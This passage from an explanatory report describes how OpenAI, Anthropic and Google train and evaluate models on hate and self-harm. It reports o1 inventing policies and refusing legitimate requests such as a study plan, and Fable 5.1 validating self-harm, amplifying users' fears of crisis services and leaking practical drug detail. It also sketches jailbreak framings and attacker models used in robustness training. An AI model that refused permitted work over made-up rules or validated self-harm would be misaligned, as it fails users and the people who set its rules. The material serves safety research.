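To avoid this, the researchers had a computer fit the weights. For each request they generated four answers of known quality, such as one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one with the forbidden content. For each pair of a better and a worse answer, the fitting procedure reduces this loss:

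$$\max\big(0,\;1 + R_{\mathrm{tot}}(\text{worse}) - R_{\mathrm{tot}}(\text{better})\big)$$

The loss is zero only when the better answer leads by at least one point. In the example, the polite refusal beats the insulting one by only 0.5, so fitting would increase the penalty for judgemental language. Fitting takes a few minutes on a laptop, so correcting a mistake is much faster than with human labels.

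The team also tried setting the weights by hand. Making them ten times larger raised the share of refusals in the ideal style from 2.9% to 67.5% and the share of safe answers from 96.2% to 98.6%. However, the share of harmless requests the model answered fell from 90.3% to 87.7%.

For the main results, members of the research team judged answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Training | Safe answers | Harmless requests answered | Combined score (F1) |
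|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety labels | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

Rule-based rewards achieved the best combined score, but this score counts an unsafe answer and a needless refusal as equally bad. The model trained with rule-based rewards gave unsafe answers to about 4% of unsafe prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, compared with about 0.2% for the model trained with human labels. A provider more worried about unsafe answers than needless refusals might reasonably prefer the human labels.

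With the default settings, the models handled the empathetic style for self-harm conversations poorly. They improved after the researchers raised the number of self-harm conversations in training from about a quarter of the number of harmless requests to roughly the same number.

As with Constitutional AI, only the grader sees the rules. The model in training sees the total reward.

### Deliberative alignment

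In December 2024 OpenAI announced a method that teaches the rules to the model itself. *Deliberative alignment* (2024), by Melody Guan and colleagues, describes this work on the company's o-series reasoning models. A reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, in which it works through the problem, before it answers. For the forum request, training would go as follows.

1. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model trained to be helpful, with no safety data.
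2. It puts its rules on hate into the system prompt, above the forum request. The model writes a chain of thought that refers to the rules, and then a refusal.
3. A judge model that also has the rules filters out poor examples. OpenAI then removes the rules from the prompt and fine-tunes the model on the request, the chain of thought and the refusal.
4. In reinforcement learning, a reward model with access to the rules scores new answers.

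After step 3, the model has practised citing rules that are no longer in its prompt, so it has to learn their content as well as how to apply them. OpenAI argues that this is an advantage over Constitutional AI, where the model must work out the rules from labelled examples. People still write the rules, but no one has to write or label the answers.

OpenAI (2024) tested o1, one of the models it trained this way, on a difficult set of requests for forbidden content. It found that 92% of o1's answers were safe, compared with 71% for GPT-4o, an earlier model that doesn't reason before answering. But the published breakdown of that set has no category for hate or self-harm. The closest category is threatening harassment, where the share of safe answers rose from 84.5% with GPT-4o to 92.8% with o1.

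OpenAI reported results for hate and self-harm separately on WildChat, using the 200 conversations in each category that its moderation classifier scored highest. Safe answers rose from 94.5% to 96.5% for hate, a difference of about four conversations, and from 95% to 99.5% for self-harm instructions. On OpenAI's standard set of hateful requests, o1 scored 100% before and after the company applied its safety measures, so that test was too easy to measure any benefit.

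In these comparisons, o1, a reasoning model with this training, did at least as well as GPT-4o on hate and self-harm, and much better on some other harms. The comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training, because o1 was also more capable than GPT-4o and differed from it in many other ways.

Training a model to recall rules also creates a new kind of error, because the model can apply a rule that doesn't exist. OpenAI searched about 102,000 of o1's answers for signs of deception and found 91 in which the model had invented a policy and withheld information to comply with it. In one, a user asked for a study plan for a university application, and o1 refused after reasoning that writing one would be cheating.

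*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tests the method on small open-weight models. The researchers trained six of them on chains of thought that larger reasoning models had written for a set of requests, including some involving hate, harassment and self-harm. The small models learned to reason about safety but still sometimes gave unsafe answers. When the researchers generated eight answers to each request, more than half were safe for many of the requests that had first drawn an unsafe answer.

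When the model produced unsafe answers, its internal state stayed closer to that of the model before safety training than when it produced safe ones. Picking whichever of the eight answers had the internal state least like the old model's cut successful attacks by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the test. The older behaviour had persisted despite the new reasoning. OpenAI's models are far larger and learn from their own chains of thought, so the problem may be smaller in them. A later section discusses how deeply models learn to refuse.

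OpenAI has since built on the method for GPT-5, replacing the reward for correctly refusing with one for being as useful as safety allows (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*).

### Hidden instructions in newer methods

Deliberative alignment uses an older technique in which developers put instructions in a model's prompt, record how it behaves, and train it to behave that way without them. Anthropic used a similar method, called context distillation, in 2022. It gave instructions to a 52-billion-parameter model, recorded the probabilities of the 50 most likely next tokens at each point, and trained models to match those probabilities without the instructions.

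*EOPSA* (2026) refines the idea by using a copy of the model as a teacher that receives hidden hints. The hint for a harmful request is to refuse "with absolutely no partial compliance", and the hint for a harmless one is not to refuse or add safety disclaimers.

This makes the training signal clear only if someone has already sorted the requests correctly. If a moderator's question about a slur is labeled harmful, the teacher will demonstrate the over-refusal that OpenAI's rules forbid. The hint for harmful requests also suits hate better than self-harm, because it makes supportive guidance optional and OpenAI's rules require that guidance for self-harm.

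*Constitutional On-Policy Safe Distillation* (2026) gets its safety examples from other companies' models. The researchers gave GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 and a large Qwen model written principles and had a judge model pick the answer that was both safer and more effective. The model in training then rewrote the chosen answers in its own style. A model trained like this can pick up some of OpenAI's or Google's judgement about what is acceptable, including their mistakes.

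Graders' instructions now deal explicitly with both kinds of error. The safety instructions in *RM-OPD* (2026), a method for training graders, tell the grader to judge what an answer gives the user and to ignore its tone. Refusing a harmless request that sounds alarming counts as "a genuine failure". An answer that claims to refuse but still supplies a harmful method, which a grader looking only for an apology would miss, counts as worse than a plain refusal.

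### What filtering the pretraining data adds

All these methods change a model that has already been trained on a large amount of web text. Filtering the pretraining data leaves the model with less hateful text to learn from, but Casper and colleagues found that this gives little lasting protection against toxicity.

Filtering might even make things worse, because a model needs some exposure to hate to recognise it, particularly when it is coded or sarcastic. Without that exposure, the model could miss an insult in a user's message or fail to recognise that its own answer is offensive.

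In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained copies of a small model, OLMo-1B, on clean web text mixed with different amounts of toxic text. With more toxic text, the model's internal representation of toxicity became more distinct from its representations of other things. These models produced more toxic output without intervention, but the researchers could suppress the toxicity as the models wrote their answers, with less damage to their other abilities.

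This only partly supports the argument. The experiment used a model with about a billion parameters, and it measured how easily researchers could control toxic output, not how well a model labels hateful posts.

A provider can also rewrite harmful text instead of deleting it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) turned harmful web pages into educational text and examples of refusals, and tagged the harmful passages that remained. Together with filtering, these steps reduced the success rate of attacks from 38.8% to 8.4%, but this figure doesn't show how much filtering contributed.

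Newer training methods give providers another reason to keep some hateful text in their training data. In Constitutional AI, a model has to identify racism in an answer before removing it, and in rule-based rewards, a model has to detect whether an answer contains forbidden content. Mu and colleagues chose a grader with no safety training because it labelled such content more precisely. A provider that removed all hateful text from its data might be unable to use its own models as graders.

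### What providers disclose about current training

The published methods date mostly from 2022 to 2025, and providers reveal much less about the models they sell now. In July 2026 OpenAI described the training of GPT-5.6 in two paragraphs. It explained where the data came from and how it was filtered, and said that reinforcement learning teaches the models to reason, which helps them follow the company's policies. OpenAI had used almost the same words about policies when it described o1 in 2024.

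OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) repeats the passage on reasoning. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI said it used safety classifiers to reduce harmful text in the data, but the equivalent section for Astra mentions only reducing personal information. OpenAI may still filter out harmful text, but the section doesn't confirm it.

OpenAI discloses more about robustness training, which prepares a model for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around its refusals). In the forum example, a user whose first request is refused might claim that the posts are lines for a play, or ask for them one word at a time. OpenAI uses attacker models, including one called GPT-Red, to generate such attempts, and trains the model to withstand them.

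A model trained this way might learn to resist only the attackers used in its training. OpenAI therefore took half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests from an attacker that had not supplied training data. Astra refused at high rates on these tests, and did better than earlier models against new attackers that could adapt over several turns. This is good evidence that the training carries over to unfamiliar attacks. However, the fixed tests cover biological, violent and cybersecurity risks, so they don't show whether Astra resists jailbreaks that ask for racist posts equally well.

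Training also has to teach a model whose instructions take priority, because OpenAI's rules give the company, the application builder and the user different levels of authority. OpenAI trained o1 on examples in which these instructions conflicted, teaching it to follow the higher-ranking one. When a builder's instruction clashed with a user's, o1 followed the builder's 78% of the time, compared with 68% for GPT-4o. By September 2026, Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions in OpenAI's test. The tests differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but it now appears to be much harder for a user to override a builder's system prompt.

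OpenAI also built protections for teenagers into Astra's post-training, covering subjects including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance. The model applies them when it is told, or a system predicts, that the user is under 18.

In its section on Astra's data and training, OpenAI doesn't say how many safety examples it used, what share covered hate or self-harm, or how the reward balances safety against helpfulness. It also doesn't mention deliberative alignment by name. OpenAI reports a "safe completion rate" for Astra, which suggests it still uses some version of the approach it introduced with GPT-5. Without these details, an application builder can't tell whether a weak answer about self-harm comes from too few examples, a poor grader or a deliberate choice, and has to judge the model by testing it.

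## Training for partial answers and for conversations with people in distress

The methods described so far mainly teach a model when to refuse. That is most of what the model needs to know when a user wants five more hateful posts, but it helps much less when the user is suicidal or when the model can't tell whether a request is innocent or dangerous.

### What a flat refusal gets wrong

*AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer written for a workshop held by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, describes ending the conversation with a suicidal person as "effectively abandoning a user in a moment of crisis". It also explains that suicidal risk is a matter of degree. People can move towards a crisis and back again within one conversation, so the model's next message may matter a good deal. Anthropic gives similar reasons for training Claude to stay supportive. Crisis workers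 try to reduce isolation, help people steady their emotions and make sure they feel heard, and a refusal does none of this.

Refusals cause a different problem with ambiguous requests. Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI asked the company's o3 model for the electrical details needed to set off a firework composition from a distance. When they worded the question like an engineering problem, o3 answered in full. When they asked for the same information in a slightly more suspicious way, it refused in one sentence. The model either answered fully or gave no help, depending on the user's apparent intent, which is easy to disguise.

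### How safe-completion training works

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, grades the model's answer instead of the user's request. Yuan and colleagues developed it by changing both stages of deliberative alignment, the method from the previous section in which a model learns to reason about written rules.

During fine-tuning, the older instructions told the model to either comply or refuse. Under the new ones, it can answer fully if the request is harmless, give general guidance without operational detail if the content is restricted, or decline with a short reason and some alternatives if it can't safely help with any part of the request.

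In the reinforcement learning stage, two reward models score each answer. The safety score $s$ runs from 0 for a severe breach of the rules to 1 for full compliance, with values in between for minor breaches. The helpfulness score $h$ also runs from 0 to 1. An answer can earn a high $h$ directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by supporting the user's wellbeing and underlying goals. The reward is the two scores multiplied together:

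$$r = h \times s$$

Suppose a user asks how extremist groups recruit teenagers online and wants to see the messages recruiters send. A worried parent or a recruiter might ask this. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Helpfulness $h$ | Safety $s$ | Reward $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal that suggests where parents can get advice | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Partial answer: explains the tactics and warning signs, but writes no messages | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
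| Full answer with a set of persuasive messages | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.30 |

The partial answer easily earns the higher reward. Under refusal training, the reward would have depended on whether the model was right to comply or refuse. If the rules prohibited this request, the flat refusal would have been correct and the explanation of warning signs a mistake.

Multiplying the scores also means that an answer with a safety score of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is. Rule-based rewards, which add the scores, don't guarantee this. But a model trained with multiplied scores can still learn to commit minor breaches that make its answers more useful. If the grader had given the full answer 0.9 for safety instead of 0.3, that answer would have earned 0.9 and beaten the partial one. Training will also reward a serious breach if the grader underestimates it.

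OpenAI had to rewrite some of its rules to suit the method. Its old policy on crime required models to refuse anything that looked like a request for advice on wrongdoing. The new test is whether an answer would make a harmful act materially easier, so a model can give a broad overview to a user who asks how car thieves work. The model should still refuse a user who states a harmful intent, such as wanting to blow up a building, even if the policy would otherwise allow the information.

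Indirect helpfulness is the useful part of this scheme for someone in distress. A curt refusal could score 1 for safety, and so could a kind reply that withholds the method and asks whether the person is safe, but only the kind reply deserves a high score for helpfulness. The formula doesn't define a good reply to a suicidal person, though, so the grader must already be able to recognize one.

### What the experiments showed

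Yuan and colleagues made two comparisons using about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT traffic, with a model grading the answers. For the first, they trained two versions of a model resembling OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. The safe-completion version was safer on ambiguous prompts and about as safe on harmless and malicious ones. Its safe answers to malicious prompts also scored more than one point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Some of that gain comes from the scale, which gives hard refusals the lowest mark and answers that offer safety education or suitable alternatives higher marks.

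The second comparison was between GPT-5's reasoning model and o3. GPT-5 was safer by 9 percentage points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones, but the two models differ in much more than their safety training.

Human reviewers mostly agreed with the automatic grader. They compared pairs of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. In the controlled experiment, they found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's.

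The new training also seems to make failures less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

These results provide little evidence about hate and none about self-harm. More than half of the 9,000 prompts concerned illicit behaviour, and the other categories were erotic content, hate and private information. In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training improved safety on malicious requests for hate. However, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the faster GPT-5 model, which had the same kind of training, did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate. The method also suits hate less well, because a model can often answer a chemistry question safely in general terms but cannot give a worthwhile general version of a racist joke.

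### How partial answers go wrong

A model that tries to help with part of a request can provide too much detail. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.1 tended to refuse the explicit request and then give related practical detail. In one test it declined to give a dose for injecting a drug, then explained how to make an injection safer. Fable 5.1 scored lower than Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, mostly because of its responses to prompts about illegal drugs and partly because of its responses to prompts about disordered eating and targeted violence.

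Anthropic deliberately grades these answers strictly, and many of them discouraged drug use. Some people who work with drug users might consider the injection advice good practice. But Opus 5 had a similar weakness. Anthropic found that its answers were longer and more detailed than they should be in some conversations about reducing harm.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes steering a model to offer explanations and constructive alternatives while still refusing the same requests. This should leak less harmful information than a partial answer does, but it would also help fewer of the people whose ambiguous requests were innocent.

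A request that looks harmless can also be dangerous because of what the user wrote earlier. In May 2026 OpenAI extended safe completions to these cases by training ChatGPT to connect a request with earlier signs of distress, withhold details and guide the person towards support. Besides this change to the model itself, OpenAI added a system-level safeguard called "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier conversations. A separate model writes them when there is a serious concern, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time.

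### The October 2025 update to GPT-5

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was still working out how to measure emotional dependence and other signs of distress. On 3 October it released a new version of ChatGPT's default model, trained specifically for conversations with people in distress.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains how the company wrote detailed guides to what such conversations look like and which answers are good or bad. It then used the guides both to teach the model and to measure its progress. The guides cover three areas:

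- **Psychosis and mania.** The model should respond to the person's feelings without affirming beliefs that have no basis in reality.
- **Suicide and self-harm.** It should notice indirect signs as well as explicit ones, and direct people to crisis helplines and professional care.
- **Emotional reliance.** It should support people's relationships with other people, and not encourage an exclusive attachment to the chatbot.

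More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped with this work. Each wrote ideal answers to prompts about mental health, analysed the model's answers, rated the safety of different models or advised on the general approach. OpenAI doesn't say how many did each task, so it isn't clear how many wrote material that could be used in training.

OpenAI estimates that answers falling short of its guides became 65% less common for psychosis and mania, 65% less common for suicide and self-harm, and about 80% less common for emotional reliance, compared with the 15 August version of GPT-5. It doesn't give the underlying rates in ordinary traffic, so readers can't tell how many poor answers remain. The company also added other safeguards during the period the self-harm figure covers, so training may not account for all of that reduction.

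Clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 answers found smaller improvements, though they compared the new model with the older GPT-4o. They counted 39% fewer undesirable answers on severe mental health symptoms, 52% fewer on suicide and self-harm, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. They agreed with one another about whether an answer was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time, so for many answers they have no shared view that training could bring a model closer to.

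OpenAI published before-and-after scores from its own tests on the same day. Each score is the share of answers in which a grading model found nothing that OpenAI's policies disallow. These are the results most relevant to hate, harassment and distress:

| Test | 15 August version | 3 October version |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273* | 0.926 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507* | 0.976 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.933 |
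| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| Non-violent hate | 0.800 | 0.853 |
| Threatening hate | 0.780 | 0.791 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.653 | 0.706 |
| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 |

The asterisks mark tests that OpenAI created for the October release and then ran on the August model for comparison. OpenAI built all the tests in the table around cases that its existing models handled badly, so a score of 0.273 doesn't mean that ChatGPT had been failing nearly three-quarters of people with signs of psychosis or mania.

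This way of choosing cases also makes the new model look better than it is, because almost any change will improve results on a collection of past failures. The rise in mental health results is probably too large for this to explain. More likely, OpenAI had now defined what it wanted and trained the model to do it. Results improved much less on the two self-harm tests, which cover a problem OpenAI had been working on for years.

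### Emotional reliance as a training target

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. It made emotional reliance part of its standard tests for future models. Such reliance is hard to train against because training a model to be warm with distressed people could also make it easier to depend on.

In one of OpenAI's sample answers, a user says they like talking to AI more than to real people. The model thanks them, says it wants to add to what other people offer rather than replace it, and asks what makes these conversations feel easier. It also tells the user that it can be there "anytime". But Anthropic counted it as an improvement, when reviewing Fable 5.1's conversations about disordered eating, that the model less often promised unconditional availability or presented itself as a confidant.

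Anthropic also found a trade-off between making a model friendly and avoiding sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. It trained Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its 2025 models, to push back more, and the model was better at correcting course in conversations that had already gone wrong. Testers sometimes found the pushback excessive, so Anthropic reduced it in the larger Opus 4.5, which corrected course less often.

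### Anthropic's training and system prompt

Anthropic trains Claude for these conversations with reinforcement learning, and in-house experts advise on which behaviours to encourage. In 2025 it began working with the International Association for Suicide Prevention, which brings together clinicians, researchers and people who have coped with suicidal thoughts. Their guidance is meant to inform Claude's training and testing and the design of the app. Anthropic's announcement doesn't include their recommendations.

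Anthropic gives Claude much more specific instructions at the start of each conversation in its own apps. According to the company's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), Claude should not name any method of suicide or self-harm, even when helping someone plan how to stay safe. It should not suggest painful substitutes for self-harm, such as holding ice cubes, or tell people that self-harm helps them, even if they believe it does. If someone mentions distress and then asks about bridges or medications, Claude should withhold the information and talk about the distress.

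Some of these instructions address faults in the trained model. Before launching Fable 5.1, Anthropic found that the model sometimes validated self-harm as a way of coping by acknowledging that it can bring relief. Adding wording to the system prompt partly fixed the problem. The model's predecessor, Fable 5, had also become worse in some conversations about suicide and self-harm, and Anthropic dealt with this largely through the system prompt too.

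A system prompt is quick to change, and in this case it has a large effect. In Anthropic's test of long conversations about self-harm, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout in 60% of them without the prompt and 94% with it. OpenAI, by contrast, had concluded from its experience with flattery in GPT-4o that system prompts affect a model's answers less than post-training does. Claude's system prompt applies only in Anthropic's own apps, so builders who use the API have to write their own prompt to correct the model's behavior.

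Google has published less about its training. In *An update on our mental health work*, Jones Bell and Richardson (2026) say that Google has been training Gemini to help recognise acute mental health situations and direct people to real-world help. Like OpenAI, Google trains its model not to reinforce false beliefs, but to gently separate what a person is experiencing from what is objectively true. Google's goals are close to those of the other two companies, but its account gives no training method or scores, so there is little basis for judging how well Gemini meets them.

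### Training for users under 18

OpenAI's rules call for extra care with teenagers. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the company's safety document for an August update to ChatGPT's models, describes additional safety data used to train for this. The data trained the model not to take part in romantic roleplay with teenagers, encourage age-restricted challenges or present itself as a substitute for real relationships. It also trained the model to keep to tighter limits on subjects such as sexual content and eating disorders.

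A month later, OpenAI built its new protections for teenagers into GPT-6 Astra's post-training, and they also covered self-harm and emotional reliance. The August models must also have learned from their extra data in some form of post-training, so the difference is probably that the rules for teenagers are now a more regular part of the process. OpenAI says this made the model more consistent. Eating disorders, the weakest subject in the August tests for teenagers, were among the subjects where Astra improved most.

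When a conversation shows that a teenager needs support, the model should encourage them to talk to a parent, caregiver, teacher, counsellor or another trusted person. A parent may be the wrong choice if the trouble is at home.

OpenAI tested Astra with these protections switched on. The protections depend on knowing or predicting the user's age, so a product that never passes on the age may get the behaviour meant for adults. The model also has to notice distress, which can be hard with young people. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *A new partnership with Crisis Text Line to develop AI safety standards* says their distress can emerge indirectly, over a whole conversation, in ambiguous language that keeps changing.

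Anthropic doesn't allow under-18s on Claude.ai and disables accounts that it confirms belong to them. Google allows younger users on Gemini and has protections meant to stop it from acting as their companion, claiming to be human or using language that simulates intimacy. Jones Bell and Richardson don't specify whether these protections come from training or from safeguards around the model.

### Hotline referrals and scripted empathy

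All three companies train their models to direct people in crisis to human help, often a helpline. Saltz and Leibowicz consulted clinicians and people who had been suicidal, and learned that some people avoid helplines because a call can lead to a police visit or an involuntary stay in a psychiatric hospital. Others don't know that helplines exist, so even an automatic referral is useful to them.

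The primer also describes "Question, Persuade, and Refer", a method some crisis lines use. A helper asks directly whether the person is thinking of hurting themselves, persuades them to accept help, and then refers them to it. A chatbot that gives a phone number at the first mention of suicide skips the first two steps. Similarly, four licensed clinicians defined a minimally adequate response for Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?*, and specific resources such as a hotline were only one of the five elements. The others were acknowledging the risk, expressing concern, encouraging the person to seek help and inviting them to keep talking.

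Critics also question the decision to refer someone at all. Clinicians disagree about how far to rely on risk assessments, since people they label low-risk may act soon afterwards and people they label high-risk may suffer from unnecessary treatment. The best predictor is a person's past behaviour, which a chatbot usually knows less about than a clinician does. After Google announced changes to Gemini's hotline referrals, the bioethicist Guadalupe Hayes-Mota asked who decides when a crisis message appears. Hayes-Mota also wanted proof that developers follow clinically validated guidelines, as quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount*.

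The providers have partly answered the objection about helplines. Under OpenAI's rules, a disclaimer followed by a phone number is already a bad answer, and OpenAI trains its models to suggest friends and family as well as professionals. Anthropic tests whether Claude offers resources "without being overbearing". It tells Claude to acknowledge a user's bad experience with a crisis service without treating it as proof that all future help will fail, and still to offer resources. It also tells Claude not to promise that a helpline is confidential or will never involve the authorities, because that varies.

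Empathy is harder to train, because a model graded against a checklist can score well with a scripted reply. It could include all five of the Sentio clinicians' elements in the same few sentences every time and sound as if it weren't listening. One of OpenAI's own examples comes close to this. A frightened user believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. The model calmly denies it, then gives a five-step grounding exercise, two bulleted lists, a crisis number and several short reassurances. Each part is defensible, but together they read more like a leaflet than a conversation. Anthropic tells Claude to avoid formatting in emotional conversations because it can make them feel formal.

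Training a model to express more empathy can lead it to agree with a person's reasons for not calling for help. Anthropic's reviewers found that Fable 5.1 sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help and mildly amplified their bad experiences with crisis services. The model's system prompt now warns against reflective listening, or repeating back what a person has expressed, when this would strengthen negative feelings.

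## What the providers' own tests show

Before providers release a model, they test how it handles harmful requests and publish the results in a system card. In the cards that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026, most of the single-answer scores for hate and self-harm are above 90%. A model that scores 0.945 on self-harm probably responds badly to far fewer than 5.5% of the people who mention self-harm in ordinary use, because of how the companies choose their test cases.

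### How OpenAI builds its tests

The October 2025 scores for GPT-5 came from what OpenAI calls "production benchmarks", which are still its main tests. OpenAI introduced them because its models had come close to full marks on the older, easier tests. It bases the test conversations on difficult ones from real use that its existing models handled badly. The score is the share of answers in which an automatic grader finds nothing that OpenAI's policy disallows.

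OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates don't represent average traffic. Suppose 100,000 conversations include 200 hard ones about self-harm, and a benchmark consists of those 200. A model that scores 0.945 fails 11 of them. If it handles everything else properly, its failure rate across all 100,000 conversations is 0.011%. An app for people in distress would see a much larger share of hard conversations than ChatGPT does, so its failure rate would be closer to the benchmark's.

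An answer passes if the grader notices nothing forbidden in it. The grader can miss things, and an answer can pass without helping anyone.

OpenAI regroups its categories and keeps revising its policies, graders and test conversations, so scores from different cards are not comparable even when the test has the same name. Scores can be usefully compared only within a single table, where OpenAI has run older models through the same test as the new one.

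### The scores for GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three sizes, the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. It ran them and four earlier reasoning models on the production benchmarks, without system-level safeguards.

| Model | Hate and harassment | Self-harm | Extremism |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.808 | 0.926 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.927 | 0.961 | 1.000 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.943 | 0.987 | 1.000 |
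| GPT-5.5 | 1.000 | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.982 | 0.945 | 0.962 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.000 | 0.962 | 0.981 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.981 |

Safety scores for hate rose steadily up to GPT-5.5 and have stayed near the maximum. Scores for self-harm also rose, but dropped by seven points with GPT-5.5 and have only partly recovered. Builders therefore can't assume that a newer model is safer in every category.

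Small differences in this table probably mean nothing. OpenAI gives no sample sizes beside the scores, but all the extremism results fit a test of 53 conversations, in which one failure gives 0.981, two give 0.962 and four give 0.925. Sol's 0.982 on hate would be one failure in about 56. If the tests are that small, Sol scored lower than the cheaper Luna on hate because of a single conversation. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5.6 models perform much like their predecessors on everything in its list except gore, where they do worse.

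### A forecast for ordinary traffic

Benchmarks of hard cases don't measure how often a model breaks the rules in ordinary use, so OpenAI also estimates that rate before release with a method it calls deployment simulation. It randomly samples past text-only ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It then deletes GPT-5.5's last answer in each conversation, has GPT-5.6 Sol write a new one, and uses an automatic grader to label the results.

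The forecast for harassment was 8.6 violations per 100,000 model answers. On the hard benchmark for hate and harassment, Sol failed in 1.8% of cases, about 200 times the forecast rate.

At a rate of 8.6 in 100,000, a homework app that produced 50,000 answers a day, with conversations like ChatGPT's, could expect about four harassment violations a day, or nearly 1,600 a year. A billion answers would include 86,000 violations. The forecast rate for mental health was higher, at about 0.02% of turns, so the same app would give around ten disallowed answers a day.

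To check how accurate these numbers were, OpenAI simulated a deployment it had already carried out. It had GPT-5.5 rewrite the last answers in its own past conversations, then compared the simulated violation rates with the real ones. The median error across categories was a factor of 1.2 in either direction. An error of that size would put the homework app's daily count of harassment violations between 3.6 and 5.2. But some categories had larger errors, mostly the rarer ones. OpenAI attributes most of this to chance, since a few extra or missing violations can change a low rate considerably.

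The check compares two sets of automatic labels, so a grader that makes the same mistakes in both will look accurate. A grader that wrongly flagged only one harmless answer in 10,000 would add ten false violations per 100,000 turns, more than the whole forecast for harassment. Missing subtle cruelty would instead lower the figure. OpenAI acknowledges that its labels may be imprecise for rare behaviour.

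The method also replaces only the last answer. The earlier answers come from GPT-5.5, and the user was reacting to those. The simulation therefore can't show whether GPT-5.6 Sol would gradually apply its rules less strictly over a conversation of fifty messages.

These problems matter less when OpenAI compares two models, because the same flaws affect both simulations. OpenAI forecast about the same overall level of violations for GPT-5.6 Sol as for GPT-5.5. Only two categories changed significantly. Disallowed sexual content rose from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns, and disallowed mental health answers fell from 0.03% to 0.02%. Even these changes might be accidental, because OpenAI used a lenient threshold, under which up to one comparison in ten would appear significant by chance, and didn't correct for making many comparisons.

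OpenAI reports that it has since validated the method more thoroughly and that the forecasts correlate highly with what happens after release, though shifts in traffic can make them less accurate. It couldn't fairly check the experimental forecasts it published for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the method too much since then.

### Simulated users and long conversations

In August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna into ChatGPT. It tested them at their lowest reasoning settings, where they reason least before answering, because most people use ChatGPT that way. For hate, Sol again scored 0.982. For self-harm it scored 0.934, close to the 0.937 scored by the model it replaced, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant.

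Those tests grade one answer at the end of a fixed conversation. OpenAI has another set in which a second model plays the user, reacts to each answer and tries to get the tested model to break its rules. The grader checks every answer, and the score is the share that follow the rules.

| Simulated conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant, May | GPT-5.5 Instant, June | GPT-5.6 Sol, August | GPT-5.6 Luna, August |
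|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.852 | 0.967 | 0.901 | 0.911 |
| Mental health | 0.981 | 0.991 | 0.981 | 0.977 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.961 | 0.965 |

The share of self-harm answers that broke the rules tripled, from 3.3% with the June model to 9.9% with Sol. OpenAI confirmed that the increase was statistically significant. It reversed more than half of the improvement made between May and June, and a test of single answers would not have detected it.

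OpenAI released the model anyway, having also tested it on real users and seen no increase in undesirable answers about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. The simulated users may be more persistent than real ones. OpenAI designed them to be adversarial, and few people in distress spend a conversation trying to defeat a chatbot's safeguards. The live trial may also have been unable to detect the change. Conversations about suicide make up a small part of ChatGPT's traffic, long ones an even smaller part, and a trial needs many of them to detect a rise in bad answers. OpenAI said it would investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. Until it explains the difference, builders whose users have long, personal conversations have good reason to give the simulated result more weight than the live one.

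The August card also included OpenAI's first separate scores for teenagers. Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm and 0.808 on eating disorders, compared with the June model's 0.635 on eating disorders. OpenAI described the models as broadly comparable and found no statistically significant differences. The test probably contains few conversations, since a 17-point gain was not significant.

### GPT-6 Astra and risks that no single message reveals

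When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol on all its safety tests. Astra was also less likely to refuse harmless requests or add judgemental warnings. The two results matter together because a model can raise its safety score by refusing more.

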